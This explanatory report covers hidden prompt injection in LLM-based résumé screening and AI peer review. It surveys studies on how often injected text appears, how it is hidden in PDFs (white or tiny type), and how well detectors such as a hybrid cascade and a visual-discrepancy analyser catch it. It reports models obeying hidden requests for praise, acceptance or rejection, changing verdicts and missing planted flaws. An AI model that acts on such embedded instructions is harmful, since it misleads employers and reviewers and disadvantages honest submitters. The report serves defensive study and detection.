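# Documents with injected instructions in automated decisions: exclusion, sanitisation and audit

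## How injected text reaches an automated decision, and the possible responses

Organisations that receive more documents than their staff can read have begun using large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read them first. Employers use these models to score résumés against a job description. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence now adds an AI-generated review to the human reviews of every paper sent to its conference. Courts could use models in the same way for filings, and consulates for visa applications. A decision pipeline is the chain of steps from receiving such a document to producing a score, ranking or verdict, with a language model doing at least one of the steps.

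The person or organisation that submits a document usually has a stake in the result. Some documents contain injected text, placed there to influence the automated reader rather than to inform a human one. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, a prompt being the text a model receives as input.

Most of the evidence comes from hiring, partly because automation has gone furthest there. Roughly 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank résumés, according to a World Economic Forum figure in The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). Hiring is also an unusually clear example because, as Barach (2026) notes in *ResumeShield*, applicants supply the evaluator's input, and a recruiter may open the same file that the software processed. Text meant to steer the software therefore has to get from the file into the prompt without being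 noticed by anyone looking at the page.

### From file to shortlist

Suppose an applicant uploads a résumé as a PDF. A program extracts the text from the laid-out pages as one long string of characters. The pipeline then builds a prompt from the employer's instructions (for example, to score the candidate from 0 to 100), the job description and the extracted string. The model returns a score, another program sorts the applicants by score, and a recruiter opens the files at the top of the list. For applicants further down, the extracted string may be the only version of the résumé that anyone or anything examines.

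Working systems can be more detailed than this. Akdemir and Levy (2025), in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, describe a step that they tested at the job site Indeed. The model receives a list of N criteria set by the employer, the job description and the résumé, and returns one label per criterion:

(criteria, job description, résumé) → {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}^N

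A label of 0 means that nothing in the résumé proves or implies that the applicant meets the criterion. The test data had about ten criteria for each pair of applicant and job. The site uses labels of this kind in its summaries and explanations of matches, so a false label can mislead someone reading the summary as well as move the applicant up a list.

Hidden text, which software extracts from a file but a person reading the page does not see, enters the pipeline at the extraction step. A PDF is much like a set of drawing commands that specify each character's position, font, size and colour. A viewer follows these commands to display the page, while an extraction program collects the characters and generally discards their appearance. White letters on a white page are therefore invisible to the recruiter but become ordinary words in the extracted text. Murray (2025) notes in *PhantomLint*,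 a paper on a detection tool, that a PDF can also hold characters that a viewer never displays but a reader can still select and copy. The applicants whom Akdemir and Levy caught had all used very small white type. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter who appears in The Star's reprint of a New York Times story, found one such line only because he had turned all the text in a résumé black.

After extraction, the string that goes into the prompt does not record that one sentence was white and the next black, so the colour difference that would have exposed the injected text is lost.

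Much hidden text has a legitimate purpose. *Invisible Ink* (Wermelinger, 2025), a talk to the PDF Association, described invisible content in PDFs as omnipresent. The ordinary sources it listed include document metadata, accessibility features such as alternative text for images, and scanned pages, where software stores the recognised words to make the scan searchable. A pipeline that treated all hidden text as tampering would therefore penalise people who submitted searchable scans or accessible documents.

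Once injected text reaches the model, the model may treat it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing language models with databases. A database engine can receive a query and a user's data through separate routes, so that nothing in the data can run as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. If the sequence contains the employer's request to score a CV and, further on, a sentence in the CV asking for approval, the model may act on either. Developers can label the parts, and the interface that Akdemir and Levy used lets developers put the CV in a separate message from the instructions. David C thinks such measures impose a distinction that the technology itself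 does not make. They lower the risk, but he doubts that anything will remove it.

Barach formalises the problem by dividing the prompt into a region I, which the pipeline's operator writes, and a region D, which holds the candidate's text. An injection requires some of the candidate's text to end up in I. A simple pipeline that pastes the résumé directly after the instructions, with no separator, automatically meets this condition. Barach proposes placing the résumé between markers and declaring everything between them to be data.

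The two accounts disagree about whether region I exists for the model. If David C is right, the fence is only a strong hint. Barach's experiment cannot settle this. He ran 104 synthetic documents through a simulated model, a program that searched for commands only outside the fence, so the fence necessarily stopped every attack.

### Instructions and claims

Injected text comes in two forms, and the account above explains only one of them. Instruction injection tells the model what to do. The mildest example in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is "Hire Me". Data injection adds hidden claims without giving an order. An example from the same study is a hidden line listing software tools, "Build Tools: Ant, Maven, Gradle".

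A data injection can work even when the model correctly separates instructions from data. The hidden list of tools is data, and a model that counts it towards the applicant's skills is doing what the employer asked, so marking the résumé as data does not help. The problem is that the model reads text the recruiter does not see, and the applicant gets credit for a claim that no recruiter could question at interview. The claim may be true, as Zhang and colleagues did not check whether applicants had the skills they concealed. A false claim in visible text is a different problem, which Barach leaves out of his threat model as a matter of truthfulness.

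Hidden claims are also older than hidden instructions. Applicants were adding invisible keywords to résumés before chatbots existed, to get past software that counted matching words, and Zhang and colleagues found such résumés in their data from 2019. They suggest two reasons why the method has lasted. Many pipelines first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, which may remove an instruction to the model but keep a hidden skill. A hidden qualification also works on almost any scoring system, whereas an instruction needs a model that will follow it. The first reason is plausible but probably only part of the explanation, because Akdemir and Levy list real instructions they found in the summary and skills sections of résumés at Indeed.

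### How common injected text is

Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ, with names and contact details removed, in what they describe as the first large-scale study of the practice. They used an automated detector that searches for visually hidden text and then uses a language model to assess whether the text seems intended to manipulate. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. Of these, 993 were among 83,277 résumés (1.19%) from a candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025, and 1,037 were among 113,405 (0.91%) from employers' applicant-tracking systems between July 2019 and December 2025.

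Some of the 2,030 flagged résumés are probably false positives (untampered documents flagged as tampered). From hand checks, the researchers estimated the detector's precision, the share of flagged documents that really are tampered, at 86.1%, which would mean about 1,750 tampered résumés and 280 false positives. They call their 1% figure a lower bound because they reason that the detector must also have missed some, which is possible but unproven. Reviewers found no tampering in 100 résumés that two detectors had passed as clean, but a sample of that size can't rule out tampering in 2 or 3% of passed résumés, which would exceed the whole measured prevalence. Recall, the share of tampered documents that a check flags, therefore remains unknown for this study, and the true prevalence could be above or below the estimate of about 1%.

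Data injection accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching product and 95.7% in the tracking systems, most often as hidden lists of skills. The rest, roughly 140 résumés or one in 1,400 of the whole sample, contained instructions to the chatbot. Such instructions dominate press coverage but are a small part of what applicants hide. They made up a larger share of flags in the more recent collection (9.5% against 4.3%), which may indicate growth, though the two collections also differ in where their applicants came from.

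In the tracking-system data, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, and fell back within its earlier range, to 0.67%, in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. These declines are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which reports a noticeable increase in prevalence over the past one to two years.

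The number of tampered résumés kept rising, though, because the total number of résumés rose. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article from Duke University, Kingery (2026) reports a sevenfold increase in tampered résumés between July 2024 and November 2025. Since the rate of tampering fell by about a third over those months, this would mean that roughly ten times as many résumés passed through the product. The count matters to an employer with a fixed number of staff to check flagged files, but it is weak evidence that applicants are becoming more inclined to tamper.

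Other figures vary widely. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles some 300 million applications a year, told reporters that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, although The Independent quotes its head of data science as saying that a "single digit percentage" of all résumés contain it. Hidden text is a broader category than injected text, which may explain part of the gap. In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), 41% of US job seekers admitted to having used hidden text against AI filters. The survey figure would be higher than a count of résumés if some respondents had used hidden text in only a few applications. Even so, if 41% of applicants had used it in only one application in ten, about 4% of résumés would contain it, which is four times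 Greenhouse's platform count. The counts of actual files deserve more trust than the survey, but the difference suggests that either detectors miss a great deal or many respondents understood the question to cover something milder.

None of these figures measures whether the tampering worked. The résumés Zhang and colleagues analysed came with no record of who was shortlisted or hired, and the researchers chose not to test injected text on live hiring systems because they feared harming real applicants.

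No comparable rate exists for academic papers. Lin searched the preprint server arXiv for known phrases and by 7 July 2025 had found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts addressed to AI reviewers. The prompts called for a positive review in ten manuscripts, a recommendation to accept in three, and both in two. In the other three, they gave an outline for the review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial faults to mention. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers. Lin treats 18 as a minimum because authors can insert a prompt for the confidential review and delete it before posting the paper publicly. Because he searched only for the wording of instructions, his catalogue does not show whether authors also hide claims in papers, as applicants do in résumés.

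### Four responses, two questions

An organisation that expects injected text will usually add screening, a step that checks documents for it before the decision. (Recruiters also use the word for sifting candidates, which is a separate activity.) When screening flags a document, the organisation has four broad options. Exclusion removes the whole document from consideration. Stripping, or sanitisation, deletes the injected text so that the decision is based on the rest. Quarantine holds the document undecided until a person has looked at it. The organisation can also leave the text in place and rely on the model to ignore it. Whatever the official policy, the text also stays in after a miss, when screening passes a tampered document as clean. The organisation also needs a rule for when a check crashes or runs out of time. A pipeline that then lets the document through fails open, and one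 that holds it back fails closed.

Choosing any of these options settles both which text may inform the decision and whether the person who submitted the document should be worse off because of what it contained. Often, nobody has considered these two questions separately.

| Response | Text that informs the decision | Consequence for the submitter |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | None | Loses any decision on the merits |
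| Stripping | The document without the injected text | None, unless a separate rule imposes one |
| Quarantine | Whatever the human reviewer allows | Delay, then whatever the reviewer decides |
| Leaving the text in | All of it | None, and a possible gain if the model acts on it |

Recruiters tend to treat the questions as one. Natalie Park, who recruits for the e-commerce company Commercetools, told The New York Times that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidate, because she wants people who present themselves honestly. She is judging character, but she also discards the visible résumé, which may describe a well-qualified person. Taylor, who found the white line by changing the font, phoned the applicant and got "a bit of an apology, a bit of a laugh". He told the paper that some managers see such a line as deceit and others as a stroke of genius. They could all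 agree that the line should not affect the score and still disagree about the applicant.

The answers also depend on different evidence. Knowing that the page does not show a sentence to human readers, or that the sentence addresses the software, is enough to keep it out of the decision. A mistake there does little harm, since deleting the invisible text layer of a scanned page leaves the visible page unchanged. To punish the submitter fairly, one would want to know who wrote the text and why. Murray found a preprint containing a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to work a particular phrase into its review and change nothing else, so that the authors could tell if a reviewer had used a chatbot. That instruction should not influence a review, but it is hard to see what advantage its authors sought. Lin considers the same excuse for the 18 manuscripts he examined and rejects it because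 a real trap would use a neutral instruction, and the instructions in these manuscripts were all for praise.

Software can handle the questions separately. In Barach's design, each document follows two parallel paths. One produces a risk score and a list of findings, which the operator can use to reject the document or hold it for human review. The other cleans the text that the model will receive. An operator can clean every résumé and leave any accusation to a person who has seen the findings.

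The résumé study shows how easily people can treat a finding about a file as a finding about the applicant. Zhang and colleagues label the flagged résumés "malicious" and include a section on profiling malicious applicants by education and seniority. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that the team does not attribute malicious intent to the applicants, some of whom may have filled in a downloaded template without knowing it contained hidden text.

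## What injected text does to a decision when it is left in

Researchers test whether injected text changes a decision by giving a model the same document with and without the text and comparing the results. The effects they have found range from no difference to complete control of the verdict.

### One injected résumé among ten

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job that required at least five years' experience, and asked a model to rank them from 1 (best) to 10 with no ties. In the equal pool, every candidate had five years' experience. In the mixed pool, five candidates had five years and five stronger candidates had ten. The résumés otherwise shared a template, and the researchers shuffled their order in the prompt between rounds.

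The researchers then added one of two sentences to a single résumé. The descriptive sentence called the candidate exceptionally well qualified. The instructive sentence told the model to place the candidate above all other applicants, whatever the résumé contained. Neither added a skill or qualification. The main measure was rank gain:

rank gain = rank without injection − rank with injection

A résumé that moves from sixth place to second gains four places. The success rate is the share of rounds in which the résumé moved up. Each setting ran for 100 rounds on two models, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini and the open-source DeepSeek-V3.2.

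| Injected candidate | Model | Descriptive: average gain (success rate) | Instructive: average gain (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) |
| Equal pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Mixed pool, ten years | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) |
| Mixed pool, ten years | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Mixed pool, five years | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
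| Mixed pool, five years | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

In the equal pool, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the injected résumé almost as far up as possible. Ten interchangeable candidates have an average rank of 5.5, so an injection can gain at most 4.5 places on average, and the praise and the instruction each gained more than four. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored the praise but often followed the instruction.

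The rank gains are probably more reliable than the success rates. For GPT-4o-mini and the descriptive sentence in the equal pool, the average gain was 0.638 places, but only 7.4% of rounds were successes. For successes alone to produce that gain, they would have to average at least 8.6 places, and the largest possible jump is nine.

Near-equal candidates are vulnerable because the model must rank them in strict order even when their résumés don't distinguish them. A sentence of praise can then break the tie. In the mixed pool, where the model also weighs five extra years of experience, the average gain from praise under DeepSeek-V3.2 across both groups of candidates falls from 4.2 places to 2.2.

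The instruction's effect depended less on candidate quality. Under DeepSeek-V3.2 it raised candidates by an average of 4.2 places in the mixed pool, slightly more than in the equal pool. Baxi and colleagues' general finding that differences in quality weaken injection therefore holds only for their other three combinations of model and sentence. They also write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which understates this result. The five weaker candidates' average rank was at worst 8 before injection, so a gain of 6.5 places puts the injected candidate at 1.5 or better on average, ahead of nearly all the candidates with twice the experience.

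### When other applicants inject too

Baxi and colleagues also put the same sentence into several résumés at once. The gains shrank as the number of injected résumés grew, and under DeepSeek-V3.2 the success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten contained it. Some of this decline is simple arithmetic, because only one candidate can come first. Suppose that k of the ten résumés contain the sentence and that the model puts all of them above the rest, in random order. In the equal pool, the average changes would be:

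gain for an injected résumé = (10 − k) / 2

loss for a résumé without injection = k / 2

In the simple model, a single injector gains 4.5 places, five injectors gain 2.5 each, and ten gain nothing. An honest applicant loses half a place when one rival injects and 4.5 places when nine do. However many rivals inject, an applicant finishes 4.5 places higher by injecting than by abstaining. Baxi and colleagues describe screening as more resilient when manipulation is widespread, but they did not measure what happened to the candidates who abstained. If the model is roughly right, those candidates do worst when injection is common.

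Actual applicant pools are probably closer to the case of a single injector. If 1% of résumés contain injected text, roughly the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, and applicants act independently, about 10% of ten-résumé pools would contain at least one injected résumé, and about 95% of those would contain only one.

The sizes of these effects may not carry over to other jobs or larger pools. The experiment used one job advertisement, and years of experience stood in for everything an employer might value. The résumés were plain text, so the experiment tested only the effect of injected text that reaches the model, not whether text hidden in a PDF would reach it. It also left out the most common kind of tampering, a hidden list of skills. Hidden skills that match the job description could well have a larger effect than a compliment, but the experiment did not measure this.

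### Hidden requests in research papers

In academic peer review, the model usually judges one paper at a time, so injected text only has to change a score or a recommendation, without making the paper rank above others.

*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) tested four versions of one urology manuscript, one without flaws and three with deliberate flaws in the methods, results or discussion. In half of the tests, the manuscript also contained a line of white text that called it excellent and recommended acceptance without revision. Three small models reviewed every version 30 times under each condition. With a neutral request for a review, the hidden line raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance from 0% to nearly 100%. Average scores on a five-point scale rose from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 3.14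 to 4.85 for GPT-4o-mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 for Claude 3 Haiku.

The hidden line also damaged the content of the reviews. The share of reviews that found every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%, and for flaws in the methods section it fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. An editor who ignored the recommendation and read only the criticisms would still have had a worse review.

Asking the models to be strict did not solve the problem. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o-mini almost never did, but it recommended minor revision instead and gave higher scores, so a journal that looked only at acceptances would have considered the defence successful. The 30 repetitions show that each model behaved consistently on this manuscript, but they are much weaker evidence about other manuscripts.

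Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, ran a larger test with 180 manuscripts in cardiology and critical care, half of them already published. They first asked four chatbots to accept or reject each manuscript, then hid a request for the opposite verdict in it and asked again. The verdict changed in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%). DeepSeek-V3 changed every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 97.8% of cases, GPT-4 in 82.8% and Claude Opus 4 in 57.2%. When the reviewer's prompt told the model to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript, the verdict still differed from the original in 76.8% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the hidden text in 61.1% of the manuscripts but changed its verdict in 99.4%.

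These totals mostly reflect attempts to get a paper rejected, which few authors would want for their own work. The models had accepted most manuscripts at first, so 643 of the 720 hidden requests asked for rejection. Among the 77 that asked for acceptance, 58 (75%) succeeded without the warning and 31 (40%) with it. For Claude Opus 4, successes fell from 15 of 32 to 3 of 32. The study concludes that a warning makes no meaningful difference, which is about right for requests to reject (86% against 81%). The warning seems to have helped considerably against requests to accept, the kind an author would make, though 77 cases are few. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation, since each model reviewed each manuscript only once per condition.

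Injected text can also prevent a decision from being made. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden text meant to stop a chatbot from reviewing a paper. An author might use such text to deter reviewers from breaking a ban on AI. GPT-4o failed to produce a valid review in every trial, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 35% of trials.

### Why some hidden prompts changed nothing

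A hidden request for praise is redundant if the model would have praised the paper anyway. Collu and colleagues took a prompt that real researchers had hidden in a preprint and added it to two papers rejected by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Over five runs, GPT-4o's average ratings for the two papers were 8.3 and 8 out of 10 without the prompt, and 8.7 and 8 with it. The reviews still listed weaknesses, although the prompt said not to. The researchers who hid the prompt apparently gained nothing from it, at least with this model.

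Prompts that Collu and colleagues wrote themselves had more effect. On 26 rejected papers, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 7.9 to 9.8 with one prompt and to 9.0 with another. The rating from OpenAI's o3, which was tested on two of these papers, rose from 6.4 to 9.4 and 8.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating rose from 7.2 to only 7.8 and 8.2. A high starting score therefore explains some but not all of the failures, since Gemini's rating started lower than GPT-4o's and still rose less.

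Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, separated the two explanations by giving ten models 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024, first unaltered, then with an injected request for high scores, then with one for low scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 94% of the unaltered papers as at least a borderline accept, against 43% of the human reviews. The request for high scores raised this to 100%, and the request for low scores cut it to 0%. The model followed both requests, but the first had little visible effect because the ratings were already so high. GPT-5-mini rated 54% of the unaltered papers as at least a borderline accept, and the requests changed this to 100% and 0% respectively.

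Three of the models Keuper tested barely reacted to injections in either direction. DeepSeek R1, for example, favoured 6% of the unaltered papers and 5% under each injection. But 70% of its reviews gave ratings that are not on the conference's scale, as did more than half of the reviews from each of the other two. Keuper suggests that a model's ability to follow instructions precisely may also make it easier to manipulate. If so, an organisation gains little from this kind of resistance, because a model that ignores the submitter's instructions only because it follows all instructions poorly is no use for reviewing.

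The injected text may also never reach the model. In Keuper's tests, ChatGPT picked up white and tiny letters, but Google's Gemini website and a program that read an image of the page did not.

For a decision to change, the text must therefore survive extraction, the model must act on it, and the document must have been due a different result without it. The last condition makes success rates easy to misread. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, added a hidden instruction to 898 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, and looked at those that a model had first rated below 8 out of 10. Gemini 3 Flash had rated only 13.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8. The rest were already at 8 or above, so a successful injection would not have changed their outcome. The instruction lifted 62.6% of the lower-rated papers to 8 or above, which is about 8% of all the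 ICLR 2025 papers.

### How far the results hold for newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are old or small. Choi and colleagues ran their tests in May 2025, according to a preprint of their study, *Invisible Text Injection*, and several of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which dates from July 2024. Li and colleagues tested twelve models, some released in 2026. The table gives the lowest and highest results across three sets of conference papers.

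| Model | Release | Papers first rated below 8 that rose to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 26–94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 65–71% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 7–8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0–8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 63–69% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0–5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 25–68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63–71% |

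A model's developer seems to matter more than its release date. OpenAI's models became far more resistant to injected text between 2024 and 2026, while Google's small models hardly changed. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that carry out tasks rather than score documents, found a similar ranking. Injected text succeeded in 41.9% of attempts against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer OpenAI models were not always more resistant than older ones. The success rate was 26.3% against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

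The low figures for OpenAI's recent models may understate their vulnerability, however. Both peer-review experiments tested GPT-5-mini, with very different results. Keuper's sentence raised the model's share of favourable ratings from 54% to 100%, whereas Li and colleagues' instruction raised its score on only 10 to 20% of low-rated papers. The injected text was at the start of the paper in both experiments, so the difference in wording is the most likely explanation. Li and colleagues used a single well-known instruction in their main comparison, and a model that resists it may still follow other injected text.

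Reviewers' chatbots were still following some hidden text in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the organisers of NeurIPS 2026 hid instructions in submitted papers so that any AI-written review would contain telltale phrases, and the method was effective at catching reviewers who had broken the conference's ban. These instructions only added phrases to a review, which is a smaller change than altering its verdict.

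Some injections were redundant because the models already favoured acceptance, but the newest models mostly no longer do. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had twenty models review 24 submissions to ICLR 2027 without any injected text. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favoured acceptance for 82% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 12%. Gemini 3.8 Flash favoured acceptance for 79%, and the later Gemini 4 Hydrogen for 8%. Human reviewers were favourable in 31% of their reviews of the same papers. The drop also appeared in larger random samples, and telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers did not remove it.

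Injected requests for acceptance can change more decisions when a model is stricter, because it favours fewer papers to begin with. If Opus 4.6 obeyed every such request, the share of papers it favoured could rise by 18 percentage points, whereas for Opus 5.5 it could rise by 88. Guo did not test whether either model would obey. GPT-5.4 was both strict and resistant to at least one instruction. It rated 96% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, and the text that Li and colleagues injected raised only 0.4% of those to 8 or more. Strictness alone does not protect a decision, so an organisation that changes models would need to repeat the comparison with and without injected text before relying on the new model to ignore it.

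## Finding tampered documents and locating the injected text

An organisation that does not want to rely on a model to resist injected text can screen documents before the model reads them. Screening tools check the wording of the extracted text, how the file formats it, or whether it differs from the visible page. The choice of method matters most for hidden lists of skills, the most common form of tampering in résumés, because tools cannot detect them from wording alone.

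### Classifiers that read only the text

Text classifiers are the easiest screening tools to add, because they need neither the original file nor any change to the model that makes the decision. Most are small language models that developers have trained on examples of attacks and of harmless text. The classifier reads the extracted string s and returns a score f(s) between 0 and 1, which the pipeline compares with a threshold τ:

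flag the document if f(s) ≥ τ

A higher threshold gives fewer false positives but more misses. Long documents can also be a problem. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors that read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time. Some detectors ignore everything after their limit, while others score the document in pieces and use the highest score.

Larger models can do the same job. Zhang and colleagues tried three existing tools on résumés. PromptGuard is a small classifier from Meta, trained on a large collection of attacks. PromptArmor asks a general-purpose model whether the text contains an injection. DataSentinel uses a model fine-tuned to be especially sensitive to injected instructions and treats that model's susceptibility as the warning sign.

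None of these tools can detect whether a line was visible. Suppose two applicants both list "Build Tools: Ant, Maven, Gradle", one in black type and the other in white. Extraction produces the same string s for both, so the score f(s) is the same, and any threshold flags both résumés or neither. Such lists are normal in honest résumés, so a classifier that caught the hidden ones would also flag a large share of honest applicants.

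Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call data injection fundamentally undetectable from textual patterns. Some applicants hide a word-for-word copy of the job requirements, which a comparison with the advertisement would reveal. But a match would show only that the applicant copied the text, and an honest applicant may also repeat an advertisement's wording in plain view.

### Rules about visibility, followed by a model

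Zhang and colleagues built the Hybrid Cascade Detector for résumés and used it to estimate that about 1% are tampered with. The detector starts from the PDF instead of the text extracted from it, and applies four rules to each piece of text.

| Measurement | Threshold for suspicion | What the rule can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Font size | Below about 4 points | Type too small to notice |
| Distance between text and background colours | Below 15 | White or nearly white letters on a white page |
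| Standard deviation of pixel brightness | Below 3.0 | Text that blends into its background, including transparent text |
| Ink density (share of pixels that differ from the background) | Below 1.5% | Text that the file contains but a viewer barely draws |

The colour rule treats each colour as a point with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255:

distance = √[(R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²]

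Black text on a white page has a colour distance of about 442. Text with red, green and blue values all at 250 has a distance of about 9 from white, so the rule marks it as suspicious. The brightness and ink rules are applied to the rendered page, so they can catch text whose stated size and colour look normal.

If no rule finds anything, the detector treats the résumé as clean. About 2% of résumés go on to a second stage, in which a language model reads only the suspicious excerpts and labels each one as an attempt at manipulation or an accident. The detector flags a résumé if the model labels at least one excerpt as attempted manipulation. Just over 1% of all résumés are flagged, so the model must clear more than a third of those that reach the second stage.

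An operator who only wants to keep hidden text out of the decision could stop after the rules, which take about 1.1 seconds per file and require no payment to a model provider. The model's judgement of the text's purpose matters when the operator intends to take action regarding the applicant.

The detector misses instructions to the model written in ordinary black type, because they trigger none of the four rules and so never reach the second stage. A recruiter who opened the file would notice such an instruction, but perhaps nobody will open the files of low-ranked applicants. A text classifier could help catch these cases.

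### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Zhang and colleagues' second detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, finds hidden text without a list of hiding methods. It converts the résumé into page images and separately extracts all its text. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, then looks for extracted words that do not appear in the images. It also judges whether each difference looks deliberate, and returns the hidden excerpts with an explanation.

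This method can in principle find text hidden in a way that nobody wrote a rule for. But the comparison depends on a model's attention, and in long documents the model may overlook a hidden line or report that a visible line is missing from the page. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time, which would shorten each comparison but require more calls to the model.

Murray's tool PhantomLint replaces the vision-language model with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text into characters. For each block of text in a PDF or web page, it crops the block's rectangle from the page image and runs OCR on it. It treats words in the block that are missing from the OCR result as possibly hidden. Text outside a web page is easy to identify because its rectangle has no visible area, so OCR returns nothing. For PDFs, the tool first enlarges the page boundaries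 so that the extraction program also collects text beyond the edge. It also blurs low-contrast areas before OCR, presumably because the software can read faint letters that a person would miss.

PhantomLint then checks whether the candidates look like prompts for a language model. That suits its purpose, but this last step would probably miss a hidden list of programming tools, which does not look like a prompt. The Hybrid Cascade Detector's second stage checks more broadly whether the excerpt is an attempt to manipulate the screening, which can cover hidden claims as well as instructions.

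In *ChatGPT*, a paper on attacks and defences in peer review, Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) report that Murray ran the tool on more than 3,000 documents, including every paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, with very few false positives. They add that the method depends on OCR quality and could be expensive at scale.

### How well the two résumé detectors worked

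Zhang and colleagues compared their two detectors, the Hybrid Cascade Detector and the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, using GPT-5 as the model in each. Of the 62,029 résumés from the candidate-matching product that both could process, both passed 61,151 as clean and both flagged 517. The Hybrid Cascade Detector alone flagged another 276, and the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer alone flagged 85.

The researchers then checked samples by hand. They counted a flag as correct only if the excerpt was where the detector had reported it, a reader could not see it or could barely see it, and its content looked like a deliberate attempt to manipulate screening. All 100 résumés they sampled from the 517 met these conditions. So did 60 of 100 from the cascade detector's 276, and 41 of the analyzer's 85, all of which they checked. Weighting the results by the size of each group gives the overall precision:

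Hybrid Cascade Detector: (517 × 1.00 + 276 × 0.60) / 793 = 86.1%

Visual Discrepancy Analyzer: (517 × 1.00 + 41) / 602 = 92.7%

The table uses the same figures to compare four screening policies. Together the detectors found an estimated 724 tampered résumés, and the last column gives the share of these that each policy would flag. This share is not true recall, because the 724 exclude résumés that both detectors missed.

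| Policy: flag a résumé if | Résumés flagged | Precision | Share of the 724 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flag it | 517 | 100% | 71% |
| The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer flags it | 602 | 92.7% | 77% |
| The Hybrid Cascade Detector flags it | 793 | 86.1% | 94% |
| Either detector flags it | 878 | 82% | 100% |

The 100% in the first row comes from a sample of 100, so there could still be a few errors among the 517. Agreement between the detectors is nevertheless much stronger evidence than a flag from one alone. An organisation that plans to reject applicants has good reason to require agreement, while one that plans only to delete the excerpt could act on a flag from either detector.

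The detectors differ far more in speed and cost than in precision. The Hybrid Cascade Detector took an average of 1.35 seconds and cost $0.0001 per file, while the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer took 24.82 seconds and cost $0.0134. The hiring platform Greenhouse handles about 300 million applications a year. At that volume, model fees would be about $30,000 a year with the cascade detector and $4 million with the analyzer.

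Requiring agreement is cheap, however, because the analyzer would need to examine only files that the cascade detector had already flagged. For the 62,029 résumés, this would cost about $17, compared with about $830 for running the analyzer on every file. At these prices, each of the 41 tampered résumés that only the analyzer found would have cost about $20 to find.

### Why a rare problem produces so many false alarms

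Precision depends on how common tampering is as well as on the detector. Let p be the share of documents that are tampered, r the detector's recall, and q its false-positive rate, the share of untampered documents that it flags. Then:

precision = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × q]

When untampered documents greatly outnumber tampered ones, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If 1% of documents were tampered with, a detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have a precision of about 50%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, its precision would be about 17%.

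Zhang and colleagues tested the three existing tools at this base rate, using 100 résumés with confirmed injected text and 9,900 that neither of their own detectors had flagged. They report precision and recall, which can be used to estimate the numbers of résumés.

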